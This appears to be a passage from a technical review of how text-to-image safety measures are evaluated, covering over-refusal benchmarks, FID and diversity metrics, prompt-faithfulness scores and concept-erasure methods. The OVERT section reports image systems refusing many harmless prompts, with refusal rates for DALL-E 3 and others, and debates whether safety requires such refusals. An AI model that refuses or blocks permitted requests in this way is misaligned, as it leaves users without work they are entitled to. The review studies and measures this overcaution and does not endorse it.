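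The ranking of the safety methods changed too. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE left 29% of the pictures unsafe and Safe Latent Diffusion 31%, while MACE, a later erasure method, did best with 20%. In the I2P comparison above, Safe Latent Diffusion did much better than UCE. The two tests differ in prompts, judge and possibly the strength setting, so the reversal has no single clear cause.

### Measuring over-refusal

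Over-refusal is hard to measure with everyday prompts because few systems refuse them. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) provides 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous, in nine categories. For seven categories, Gemini 2.0 Flash created image requests from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse. For the other two, violence and discrimination, the existing questions were too mild or too odd, so Gemini wrote new prompts from a template.

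The same model then removed any prompts it judged harmful. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 prompts per category themselves and found that at least 92% of those Gemini had passed were harmless. Finally, they ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon-7B, a model that often refuses, and kept the prompts it refused often enough. The threshold ranged from one refusal in eight for most categories to all eight for illegal activities. This selection makes the test sensitive, but it also makes refusal rates on OVERT much higher than an ordinary user would experience.

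Gemini rewrote a sample of 1,800 of these harmless prompts into harmful ones, of which 1,785 remained after filtering. For example, a prompt for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger became a prompt for a crime-scene photograph with a dagger beside a body.

Cheng and colleagues compared five systems, two of which are DALL-E 3, accessed through its programming interface (API) and through the ChatGPT website. They added an external output filter to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has no refusal mechanism of its own. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the system refuses or if at least two of three vision-language models classify the image as harmless. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, excludes refusals and gives the share of images users received that were harmful.

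| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) | Harmful share of delivered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 83 |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5 | 57.2 | 67.4 | 76 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 83 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 54.6 | 62.2 | 83 |
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 74 |

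The systems differ widely in safe responses but very little in the last column. When a harmful prompt got past the filters, all five systems usually generated the requested image, so nearly all the difference in safety came from refusals. The judges saw the prompt along with the image, which may have made them stricter, but they judged every system this way.

*UniSAFE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer systems that handle text and images together. GPT-5 had a higher share of non-harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because it refused requests, while none of the open-source models tested showed signs of a working safety filter. An unsafe rate should therefore be reported with its denominator, either all prompts or only the pictures produced. If a system refuses 60 of 100 prompts and 10 of the other 40 pictures are unsafe, the rate is 10% of prompts but 25% of pictures.

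Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal in the OVERT results, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off. Five systems are weak support for that conclusion. The 0.898 can't come from the five averages in the table, because five untied ranks can give 0.8 or 0.9 but nothing in between. It presumably comes from their plot, which has a point for each system in each of four broad categories. Points from the same system aren't independent, because they share the same filters. The five averages give a correlation of 0.7, which random rankings would reach or exceed about 12% of the time. Without Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which refuses almost nothing, the correlation falls to 0.4.

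DALL-E 3 through the API is a counterexample in the table, since it refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also gave more safe responses to harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model and can take context into account. FLUX1.1 Pro seems to rely on checking the finished image. It refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 10% of the harmful prompts about individuals' privacy, where the image alone may look innocent.

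The two versions of DALL-E 3 are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website applies the same filters as the API, but more strictly. The website's share of safe responses was 15 percentage points higher than the API's, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 33 points higher. For a given set of filters, stricter settings probably cause more wrongful refusals, but better filters can improve both safety and over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar association in language models, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between safety and over-refusal. Its over-refusal scores barely agreed with those from XSTest, an older test, so the choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones.

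Some refusals of harmless prompts may not be mistakes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost none of these prompts, and the judges marked 10.8% of its responses as harmful pictures. If an output filter had correctly withheld those pictures, OVERT would have counted each one as an over-refusal. OVERT also treats crime in a video game as harmless, but a provider with many young users may not.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal by having Gemini rewrite the harmless prompts in safer language. On the DALL-E 3 website, refusals in the illegal activities category fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7%, and 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. A test that counted only refusals would show a large improvement, even though many users would get images they hadn't asked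 for.

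## Measuring image quality and diversity

A system can have a low unsafe rate and refuse few harmless requests but still produce blurred or repetitive pictures. Researchers usually check image quality with FID, a single number for how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. FID depends on both fidelity and diversity, so it can improve even when a safety measure makes pictures more alike.

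### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. They wanted to improve on the Inception Score, which rates generated images without using statistics of real ones. In their tests, FID rose steadily as they added more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs.

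To calculate FID, a researcher passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps 2,048 internal numbers, called features, for each image. The mean μ of a set's features gives their average position, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how they spread. With r for the real images and g for the generated ones, *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) gives the formula as:

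FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature instead of 2,048, and the standard deviation as the spread, the formula becomes:

FID = (mean_r − mean_g)² + (spread_r − spread_g)²

Suppose the real images have mean 0 and spread 1. A base model with mean 1 and spread 3 scores 1 + 4 = 5, while a safer version with mean 1 and spread 1.5 gets a lower (better) score of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The improvement comes entirely from lost variety, because the safer version's mean is no closer to that of the real images. Even a model that always produced the same picture, with mean 1 and spread 0, would score 1 + 1 = 2 and beat the base model.

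Losing diversity improves FID only if the base model's features are more spread out than those of the reference images. If both had a spread of 1, halving the model's spread would worsen FID by 0.25. Increasing it to 1.5 would also worsen FID by 0.25, so the score can't show whether a model's images vary too little or too much.

FID also compares only the means and covariances of the features. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted 512 images of random noise until their feature mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise but scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by a fresh set of real ImageNet photographs.

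Real photographs should have an FID close to zero against other photographs from the same collection. The score of 58.6 is so high because FID overestimates the distance when the sets are small. When Chen compared two sets of real images from another collection, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) found a strong bias even at 10,000 images. The size of the bias also depends on the model, according to the studies that *TRIG* (2026) reviews, and resizing or compressing the images changes the score. FID values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompts, reference images, sample sizes and image processing all match.

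### How one safety setting can raise FID and also lower it

Safe Latent Diffusion worsened FID in one published test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and improved it in another. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on ordinary COCO captions. FID was 14.43 without the safety measure and rose to 15.81, 16.90, 18.28 and 18.76 across the four strength settings, a 30% increase at the strongest. Vice and colleagues tested the strongest setting on I2P prompts, where FID fell by 18%, from 46.5 to 38.3.

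The prompts probably explain much of this. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, and the reference images are photographs of those scenes. The unprotected model already matches them fairly well, so a safety measure that alters harmless images will usually make them less like the photographs. Many I2P prompts ask for anime, digital art or the style of a named painter. An image that follows such a prompt does not look like a photograph, which helps explain why FID is 46.5 before any safety measure is applied. A safety measure that removes the style lowers FID by ignoring part of the prompt.

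Vice and colleagues show this with a prompt for a couple solving an escape-room puzzle in the style of the painter Alfred Stevens. Safe-CLIP lost much of the painted look, which they attribute to its training on COCO photographs. The example is hand-picked, though, and Safe-CLIP did not consistently worsen FID, an image-quality score where lower is better. Its FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 45.2, barely below the unprotected model's, but on Stable Diffusion 2.1 it rose from 45.4 to 50.8.

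They attribute the lower FID at Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting mainly to a loss of diversity, as in the one-feature example. This is plausible, but the total FID alone can't confirm it. FID is the sum of a term for the means and a term for the covariances, and researchers could easily report both. If the images had mainly become more alike, most of the drop should be in the covariance term.

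### Change in compactness

To measure diversity directly, Vice and colleagues first reduce each image to a few numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the images differ most. They then calculate the mean distance of the N images x from the centre c of their cluster:

compactness = (1/N) × Σ ‖xᵢ − c‖

A lower compactness value means a tighter cluster, despite the name. The change in compactness is the base model's value minus the protected model's, so a large positive change means that the images have moved closer together. The table gives the reported changes on I2P prompts, in arbitrary units.

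| Safety measure | FID, SD 1.4 | Change, SD 1.4 | FID, SD 2.1 | Change, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 0 |
| Vice and colleagues' method, safe weight 0.75 | 45.0 | 55 | 46.4 | 283 |
| The same, 0.85 | 43.4 | 248 | 54.0 | 637 |
| The same, 0.95 | 57.1 | 1,556 | 78.3 | 2,123 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 38.3 | 15,330 | 34.8 | 13,015 |
| Safe-CLIP | 45.2 | 16,075 | 50.8 | 8,547 |

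By this measure, Safe-CLIP and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion lowered diversity far more than the researchers' own method did. Plots of the reduced images also showed three clearly separated clusters for both, matching the three seeds the researchers had used per prompt. They conclude that the images had collapsed towards an average picture for each seed. If so, the starting noise influenced these numbers more than the prompt did.

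They also describe a clear relationship between FID and diversity, but the table doesn't support one. Across its six rows, the rank correlation between FID and the change in compactness is −0.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and −0.03 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. On version 1.4, Safe-CLIP has the largest change in compactness but almost the same FID as the unprotected model.

The change in compactness depends on the pixel range, the image size and the number of PCA components, so a change of 1,556 could be a tenth of the base model's spread or nearly all of it. Dividing the change by the base model's compactness would solve this. In a separate test of UCE, the distances ranged from about 14,000 to 19,000. If they were similar here, a change of 16,075 would mean that Safe-CLIP had removed nearly all of the spread.

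Such a loss is hard to reconcile with plots that show separate clusters, unless the researchers measured each image's distance from the centre of its own cluster. Three tight clusters would then count as an almost total loss of diversity, however far apart they were. The plots are good evidence that something unusual happened to the images, but the size of the loss is much harder to interpret.

The result also depends on which features PCA uses. With raw pixels, two photographs of different dogs on the same lawn may lie close together, while two copies of one picture at different brightness may lie far apart. Features from a network trained to recognise objects would probably place the two copies closer together than the two dogs.

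Finally, removing unsafe variety lowers this measure of diversity. Suppose half of a base model's images are unsafe and lie at −1, and the other half are safe and lie at +1. The mean distance from the centre is 1. If a safety method turns every unsafe image into a safe one at +1, the distance falls to 0, although the model can still produce every safe picture it could before. This effect could be large on I2P, where the classifiers flagged nearly half of the unprotected model's images. Running the comparison on harmless prompts would largely avoid it.

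### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure fidelity and diversity separately. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) first defined them for generative models, arguing that no single score can capture the different ways these models fail. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that Astolfi and colleagues used in the trade-off study described earlier.

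One method for measuring precision and recall converts every image into features and draws a sphere around each real image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. For recall, the method draws the spheres around the generated images instead and measures the share of real images inside them.

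A small example with one feature and k = 1 shows the difference between precision and recall. The real images lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the generated images at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. Each real image is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the real spheres cover everything from 0 to 5. All four generated images fall inside, so precision is 1. The generated images are only 0.1 apart, so their spheres cover 1.9 to 2.4. Only the real image at 2 falls inside, so recall is 0.25. The generated images are realistic but miss most of the real variety.

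Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared these measures with FID on four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. FID scored a version with good but less varied faces almost the same as one whose faces were nearly all broken, while precision clearly separated the two. FID also ranked a version with visible distortions as the best of the four. The 2018 method gave the lowest precision to the version with the best-looking but most uniform faces, because it works poorly when many generated images crowd into a small region. A strong safety measure can cause such crowding.

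They also found object classes, such as lemons and broccoli, where another GAN missed much of the real variety but still had a good FID. The one-feature formula explains this. If the real images of a class have a spread of only 0.2, missing all of that variety adds just 0.04 to a model's score.

Precision can also mislead, because a high score is weak evidence of good images when recall is close to zero. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports scores for older image generators alongside a human error rate, which is how often people failed to tell real images from generated ones. Of nine models, ResFlow had the highest precision, at 0.87, but fooled people only 9% of the time. StyleGAN2-ADA had a precision of 0.71 and fooled people 39% of the time. Recall was 0.01 for ResFlow and 0.51 for StyleGAN2-ADA, which matches the order given by the human error rate.

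Precision and recall both need many images and a suitable reference set. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 images from each source and k = 3, and a larger k raises both scores. For prompts that ask for artwork, photographs are as poor a reference as they are for FID. An alternative is to use the unprotected model's images for the same harmless prompts. Recall then measures how much of the original variety remains, but precision measures how closely the new images match the unprotected model's, including their faults.

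### The Vendi score

The Vendi score measures diversity alone and needs no reference images. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed it to give the effective number of different items in a set. The user chooses a function that scores the similarity of two images, with 1 for identical images and, in the simplest case, 0 for completely different ones. The scores for all pairs of n images form a matrix K. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which always sum to 1, then:

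Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

With four images, the score works out as follows:

| Images | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three alike, one different | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two different pairs of identical images | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

Unlike the change in compactness, this scale has a clear meaning. A fall from 4 to 2 means that the effective variety has halved. The score can't exceed the number of images, so comparisons need sets of equal size. It also depends heavily on the similarity function, and a function based on colour can give the same images a very different score from one based on the objects in them.

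Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi Score alongside a quality measure, because four different pictures of meaningless noise could also score 4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, the order, that changes how much rare items count. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. For three pictures that are alike and one that is different, the score is 1.97 at order 0.1 and 1.33 at infinite order, compared with 1.75 in the standard version.

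### Diversity across seeds and across prompts

A model can lose diversity in two ways. It may give nearly the same image whenever a user repeats a prompt with a new seed, or it may give similar images for different prompts. A single score for all the images doesn't distinguish between them. For example, if two prompts with two seeds each produce two pairs of identical images, the score is the same whether the images in each pair come from the same prompt or from different prompts.

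| What determines the picture | All four images | Same prompt, different seeds | Same seed, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the seed | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The overall Vendi score is 2 in both cases, although in the first a user who asks for another version gets the same picture again, and in the second changing the wording of the prompt has no effect. The clusters that Vice and colleagues found for Safe-CLIP and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion resemble the second case, so the main loss there may be across prompts, with variety across seeds partly intact. They inferred this because the number of clusters matched the number of seeds. Calculating diversity separately for each seed and each prompt would test it.

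FID has a related weakness when a COCO test uses one image per caption, as is typical, because a model that always drew the same picture for a given caption could still get a good score. To detect that failure, researchers need to generate several images per prompt and calculate diversity within each prompt before averaging. Three seeds are few for this purpose, since the Vendi score for each prompt can then only range from 1 to 3.

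### Newer replacements for FID

Most proposed replacements for FID change the features, the distance or both. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from *Demystifying MMD GANs*, keeps the Inception features but compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity between the sets. This removes FID's bias from small samples. But KID can miss a loss of diversity. In one of Chen's tests, with 100 features and 100 samples per set, KID detected a 5% to 25% reduction in spread less than a quarter of the time.

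Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking FID* that Inception features poorly represent the varied output of modern text-to-image models. Their alternative, CMMD, applies a similar kind of distance to CLIP features and makes no assumption about their distribution. According to *M3-Score* (2026), which discusses measures for medical images, they showed that FID can contradict human raters and even improve when images are distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently. This makes CMMD a better overall distance, but it doesn't separate fidelity from diversity. As *CADMA* (2026) points out, a better CMMD score, like a better FID, could come from either or both.

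Chen's proposed metric, ZID, reports a signed result for spread alongside its overall score, so it can indicate whether generated images vary less or more than real ones, which the I2P comparison does not show. When Chen raised the guidance scale on two diffusion transformers, ZID correctly showed the resulting loss of diversity as too little spread. However, Chen tested generators of objects and faces, with no text prompts or safety measures, so ZID's usefulness for safe image generation is plausible but untested.

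### Human ratings

People can judge fidelity without a reference set or a choice of features, but their answers depend on the question they are asked. Schramowski and colleagues showed users pairs of images generated from DrawBench, a set of test prompts. One image in each pair was made with Safe Latent Diffusion and the other without it. At the strongest setting, 63.6% rated the safer image as better or equal in quality. The figure was between 62.4% and 63.7% at the other three settings, even though FID rose with every increase in strength. The researchers conclude that users slightly preferred the safer images.

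The figures don't establish that preference, because they count ties in favour of the safety measure. At the strongest setting, 36.4% of answers favoured the original outright. The other 63.6% combine ties with preferences for the safer image, so if ties made up more than 27.2% of all answers, the original won more often. A study should report wins, losses and ties separately. The results do suggest that individual pictures didn't obviously lose quality when FID on COCO rose.

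Ratings of single images also don't measure diversity, since a model could repeat one excellent picture and win every comparison. Raters need to see several images per prompt side by side to judge diversity. They also need to know which attribute to compare, as the pilot by Albuquerque and colleagues showed.

Large human studies are expensive, so researchers often use a model trained on human preferences instead. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* reports that one such model, ImageReward, agrees with human rankings better than FID or CLIP score does. ImageReward scores one image at a time, so it can replace human ratings of individual images but cannot measure diversity.

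## Measuring prompt faithfulness and semantic disruption

FID does not use the prompt, so a sharp picture of a dog can score well even when the user asked for a boy. To catch such errors, researchers measure prompt faithfulness, which is how well an image matches its prompt. They can measure faithfulness for any single model, but to measure semantic disruption they must also compare that model with the unprotected one. A drop in faithfulness on harmless prompts is one sign of disruption.

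### The CLIP score

The most common measure of faithfulness is the CLIP score. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced it to judge captions for photographs. CLIP turns the image into one row of numbers, v, and the text into another, c. Each has 512 numbers in the version they used. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between the two rows:

CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

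Hessel and colleagues found that the cosine generally fell between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied it by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1. Papers on image generation often report the cosine itself or 100 times that value, so 0.265 and 26.5 can be the same result.

CLIP was trained to pick out each image's own caption from many others. Most of the other captions describe quite different scenes, so recognising the objects is usually enough to find the right one. Training therefore did little to teach CLIP to count objects or match colours to them. CLIP's score is fairly reliable at detecting a wrong object. When Hessel and colleagues swapped one noun in true captions, such as bicycle for motorcycle, the true caption scored higher than the altered one 87.2% of the time. But if the prompt is "a green bench and a red car" and the picture shows a red bench and a green car, the score may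 hardly change, because every object and colour in the prompt is present.

### Scoring with questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced the single comparison with a list of questions. A language model, GPT-3, picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. A second language model answers them from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two disagree. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the picture, and the TIFA score is the share it gets right. These are the questions for "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", before filtering:

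| Element | Yes/no question | Question with a choice of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Is this a dog? | What animal is in the picture? (dog) |
| Wet | Is the dog wet? | Is the dog wet or dry? (wet) |
| Standing | Is the dog standing? | What is the dog doing? (standing) |
| Beach | Is this a beach? | What type of place is this? (beach) |
| Ocean | Is there an ocean? | What type of place is this? (ocean) |
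| Next to | Is the dog next to the ocean? | Is the dog next to or in the ocean? (next to) |

Suppose only the six yes/no questions remain. A picture that is correct except that the dog is dry scores 5/6, or 0.83, and the failed question identifies the error. A picture of an empty beach scores 2/6, or 0.33, because it fails the question about whether there is a dog and the three questions that depend on it.

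The full TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. Hu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.60 between TIFA and human judgements, compared with 0.33 for the CLIP score, which is a clear improvement but only moderate agreement. Two thirds of the questions are yes/no questions whose correct answer is always "yes", so a question-answering model biased towards "yes" will inflate the score.

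*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses B-VQA, a stricter question-based score, for prompts that pair objects with colours, shapes or textures. For "a green bench and a red car", B-VQA uses "a green bench" and "a red car" as separate questions and multiplies the probabilities of a "yes" to each. A correct picture might score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one with the colours swapped might score 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. TIFA would still give the second picture credit for containing a bench and a car.

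Multiplying the probabilities also exaggerates percentage falls. If both probabilities drop from 0.9 to 0.8 (11%), their product drops from 0.81 to 0.64 (21%). Percentage falls in B-VQA and TIFA are therefore not directly comparable.

T2I-CompBench++ also covers positions and counts, which it scores with an object detector, and relations such as "holding" or "watching". For these relations, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) lists CLIP similarity as one of several possible scores, and *Divide and Conquer* (2024) uses it. The score varies little in the *Divide and Conquer* results. It rises only from 0.308 to 0.311 between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, while the colour score rises from 0.377 to 0.637.

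### How far harmless phrases move after an edit

Vice and colleagues measure disruption directly, using proximal concepts. They asked GPT-4o for ten harmless word associations close to the imagery of each I2P category, 70 phrases in all. For each phrase, they measured the cosine similarity between the unedited model's result and its result with no prompt, and did the same for the edited model. The shift is the change in similarity. A larger shift means the phrase has moved closer to the no-prompt result and so lost more of its meaning. They also measured the shift for the removed concepts.

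If a phrase's similarity to the no-prompt result rises from 0.400 to 0.535, for example, the shift is 13.5 after multiplying by 100. The published formula subtracts the edited model's similarity from the original model's, which would make this shift negative. The reported positive shifts make sense only if the researchers reversed the subtraction or ignored the sign.

| Edited model | What they compared | Mean shift, removed concepts | Mean shift, proximal concepts |
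|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Images | 18.3 | 13.5 |
| Receler | Images | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text embeddings | 16.6 | 17.5 |

The last row, for Safe-CLIP, isn't on the same scale as the other two. Vice and colleagues compared embeddings for Safe-CLIP, which edits the text encoder, but compared generated images for the other two methods, using 100 images for each phrase. A shift of 17.5 between embeddings could therefore mean a larger or smaller change in the pictures than a shift of 13.5 measured between images.

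The explanation based on closeness also fits these results poorly. If an edit's effect faded with distance from its target, the removed concepts should have moved the most, but for Receler and Safe-CLIP the harmless phrases moved slightly farther. The gap was larger in Receler's violence category, where the removed concept moved by 3.2 and the harmless phrases by 9.6. The edits may have disturbed the model generally rather than just around the removed concepts. Testing phrases with no link to harm, such as "a bowl of fruit", would help distinguish these explanations, but Vice and colleagues did not include any.

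The choice of phrases is another weakness. Most are idioms, such as "killer instincts", "slashing prices" and "high on life". Few people would type them into an image generator, and it's unclear what a faithful picture of them would show. Some also aren't clearly harmless as pictures. "Smash and grab" is a kind of robbery, and a model that takes "taking a stab at it" literally may draw a stabbing. If an edit removes that picture, the test counts it as disruption. Ordinary prompts about kitchen knives, red coats or swimwear would better represent the harmless images users could lose.

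The measure also detects only movement toward the no-prompt result. When Safe-CLIP turned the boy into a dog, the new picture had a clear subject and may have been no closer to that result than the old one. Comparing the edited model's picture with the original model's for the same prompt and seed would catch this change.

Vice and colleagues assign zero disruption to every method that does not change the model's weights, including their own, and they also use this zero in their SaDi index. They reason that such methods leave safe prompts unchanged. For their own method, that is true only if the detector recognises the prompt as safe. The detectors caught about 99% or more of the I2P prompts, but Vice and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate on harmless prompts, and in the safety tests they used the datasets' labels instead of the detectors. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless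 prompts, the method would steer those prompts towards a phrase such as "full clothing". The 70 idioms would test this well, since "killer instincts" could easily land near the violence cluster.

The zero is wrong for Safe Latent Diffusion, which has no such detector. The next study found that the method lowers faithfulness on harmless prompts.

### Faithfulness losses that FID misses

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested eight published safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated one image for each TIFA prompt, always with the same seed, and used a newer model, Qwen-3-32B, to answer the questions. They computed FID and the CLIP score from 10,000 images generated from COCO captions.

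The last column of the table gives the attack success rate, the share of prompts that still produced nudity according to NudeNet. The rate is averaged over the sexual prompts from I2P and four sets of prompts designed to defeat safety measures. SAGE is the researchers' own method.

| Model | TIFA | Change in TIFA (%) | CLIP score | FID | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 76.3 | | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
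| SAGE | 75.4 | −1.2 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |
| RECE | 74.8 | −2.0 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 73.9 | −3.1 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
| DES | 71.6 | −6.2 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | −8.4 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | −17.3 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
| MACE | 62.6 | −18.0 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | −20.4 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | −21.2 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1 |

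Safe Latent Diffusion does not change the model's weights, but it lost more prompt faithfulness than RECE, which does. Whether a method changes the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much semantic disruption it causes.

DES is the clearest case of a loss in prompt faithfulness that FID does not reveal. It retrains the text encoder to map sexual prompts to a distant, safe embedding. Its FID is better than the unprotected model's, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower. The score fell 13 points on questions about food, from 84.1 to 71.1, but just over one point on questions about position.

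The case against the CLIP score is weaker than Yousaf and colleagues suggest. In this table, the CLIP scores put the ten models in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. The CLIP score's errors on single pictures seem to average out over thousands of images, so it can still rank methods whose losses differ widely. However, the differences in CLIP score look small, so a loss like DES's 1.0 of 26.5 points is easy to dismiss.

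Yousaf and colleagues report that the CLIP score for DES is about 0.30 in every category, including food. However, they compare an absolute CLIP score with a change in TIFA. To show that the CLIP score did not reflect the loss on food, they would also need the unprotected model's CLIP score for food.

The losses may be larger on detailed prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the unprotected model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES scored 21% lower than the unprotected model, compared with 6% lower on the shorter TIFA prompts, although the two scores are on different scales.

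### Contraction of the embedding space and SAGE

Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to the text encoder. Their first measure is the spread of the embeddings z of B harmless prompts, each scaled to length 1, around their mean z̄:

spread = (1/B) × Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

The spread ratio is the spread after safety training divided by the spread before it. A ratio below 1 means the prompts have moved closer together, which gives the denoising network less information to distinguish them. The ratio was 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, which also lost more faithfulness.

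The second measure is the overlap between each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training. In the original encoder, "Three golden retrievers" might be closest to "Three dogs", but after training it might be closer to a prompt about cats. The overlap is the number of neighbours on both the old and new lists, divided by the number on at least one of them. If a prompt keeps four of its five neighbours, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The mean overlap was 0.52 for DES and 0.50 for AdvUnlearn.

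Within DES, the categories that lost the most faithfulness were also those whose embeddings contracted and were reshuffled the most. Faithfulness loss correlated at −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with the overlap. These correlations come from about a dozen categories of one method, and both measures may reflect some other effect of the training.

SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) provides a more direct test, because it changes the geometry deliberately. It starts from DES, whose training loss already has a safety term and a term that keeps each harmless prompt near its original position. SAGE adds two more terms:

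total loss = safety + λ₁ × position + λ₂ × spread loss + λ₃ × neighbour loss

The spread loss is max(0, original spread − current spread), so it penalises contraction but allows expansion. The neighbour loss takes the 15 prompts most similar to each prompt in the original encoder and penalises changes in the pattern of similarities among them. The unmodified neighbour loss also restored some of the old associations with nudity, and the attack success rate in a smaller test was 4.3%. Yousaf and colleagues therefore add the embedding of "nudity" to each harmless prompt before the comparison, which lowered the rate to 1.1%.

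| Terms added to DES | TIFA | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 1.0 |
| Spread loss | 74.5 | 1.1 |
| Neighbour loss | 76.0 | 1.7 |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 1.2 |

Each term recovered most of the lost faithfulness on its own, which supports the explanation better than the correlations do. No row beats another on both safety and faithfulness, so even here, gaining a little faithfulness means giving up a little safety. The abstract reports SAGE's gain over DES as 5.0%, which is the difference between DES's 6.2% fall and SAGE's 1.2% fall. The actual gain is 3.8 points, or 5.3% of the DES score.

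Contraction of the text embeddings can't explain every loss in the larger table. MACE changes the denoising network but not the text encoder, so its spread ratio must be 1. It still lost 18% on TIFA. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE doesn't apply to such methods.

### Damage to composition after erasure

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including one in two versions. They measured erasure on 200 I2P prompts for which the unprotected model always produced nudity. They then used ChatGPT to remove the nudity from each prompt, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example, and scored the images generated from the rewritten prompts with B-VQA. These prompts are far closer to real requests than idioms are.

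They also ran T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, a simpler test of objects, colours, counts and positions. The prompts in these tests, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", are unrelated to nudity. The table shows selected methods, with changes relative to the unprotected model.

| Method | Nudity erased (%) | B-VQA, rewritten prompts (%) | T2I-CompBench++ mean (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0 | | | 17.87 |
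| ResAlign-u | 100 | −11.4 | −2.8 | 18.49 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −64.5 | −36.6 | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | −92.7 | −83.7 | 73.11 |
| ACE | 99.5 | −14.7 | 0.0 | 18.34 |
| RECE | 97.5 | −12.1 | −5.1 | 17.78 |
| Receler | 95.0 | −4.0 | −6.7 | 18.18 |
| UCE | 93.5 | −1.8 | +1.2 | 18.24 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −36.6 | −16.6 | 18.82 |
| FMN | 32.0 | −6.6 | −3.5 | 17.71 |

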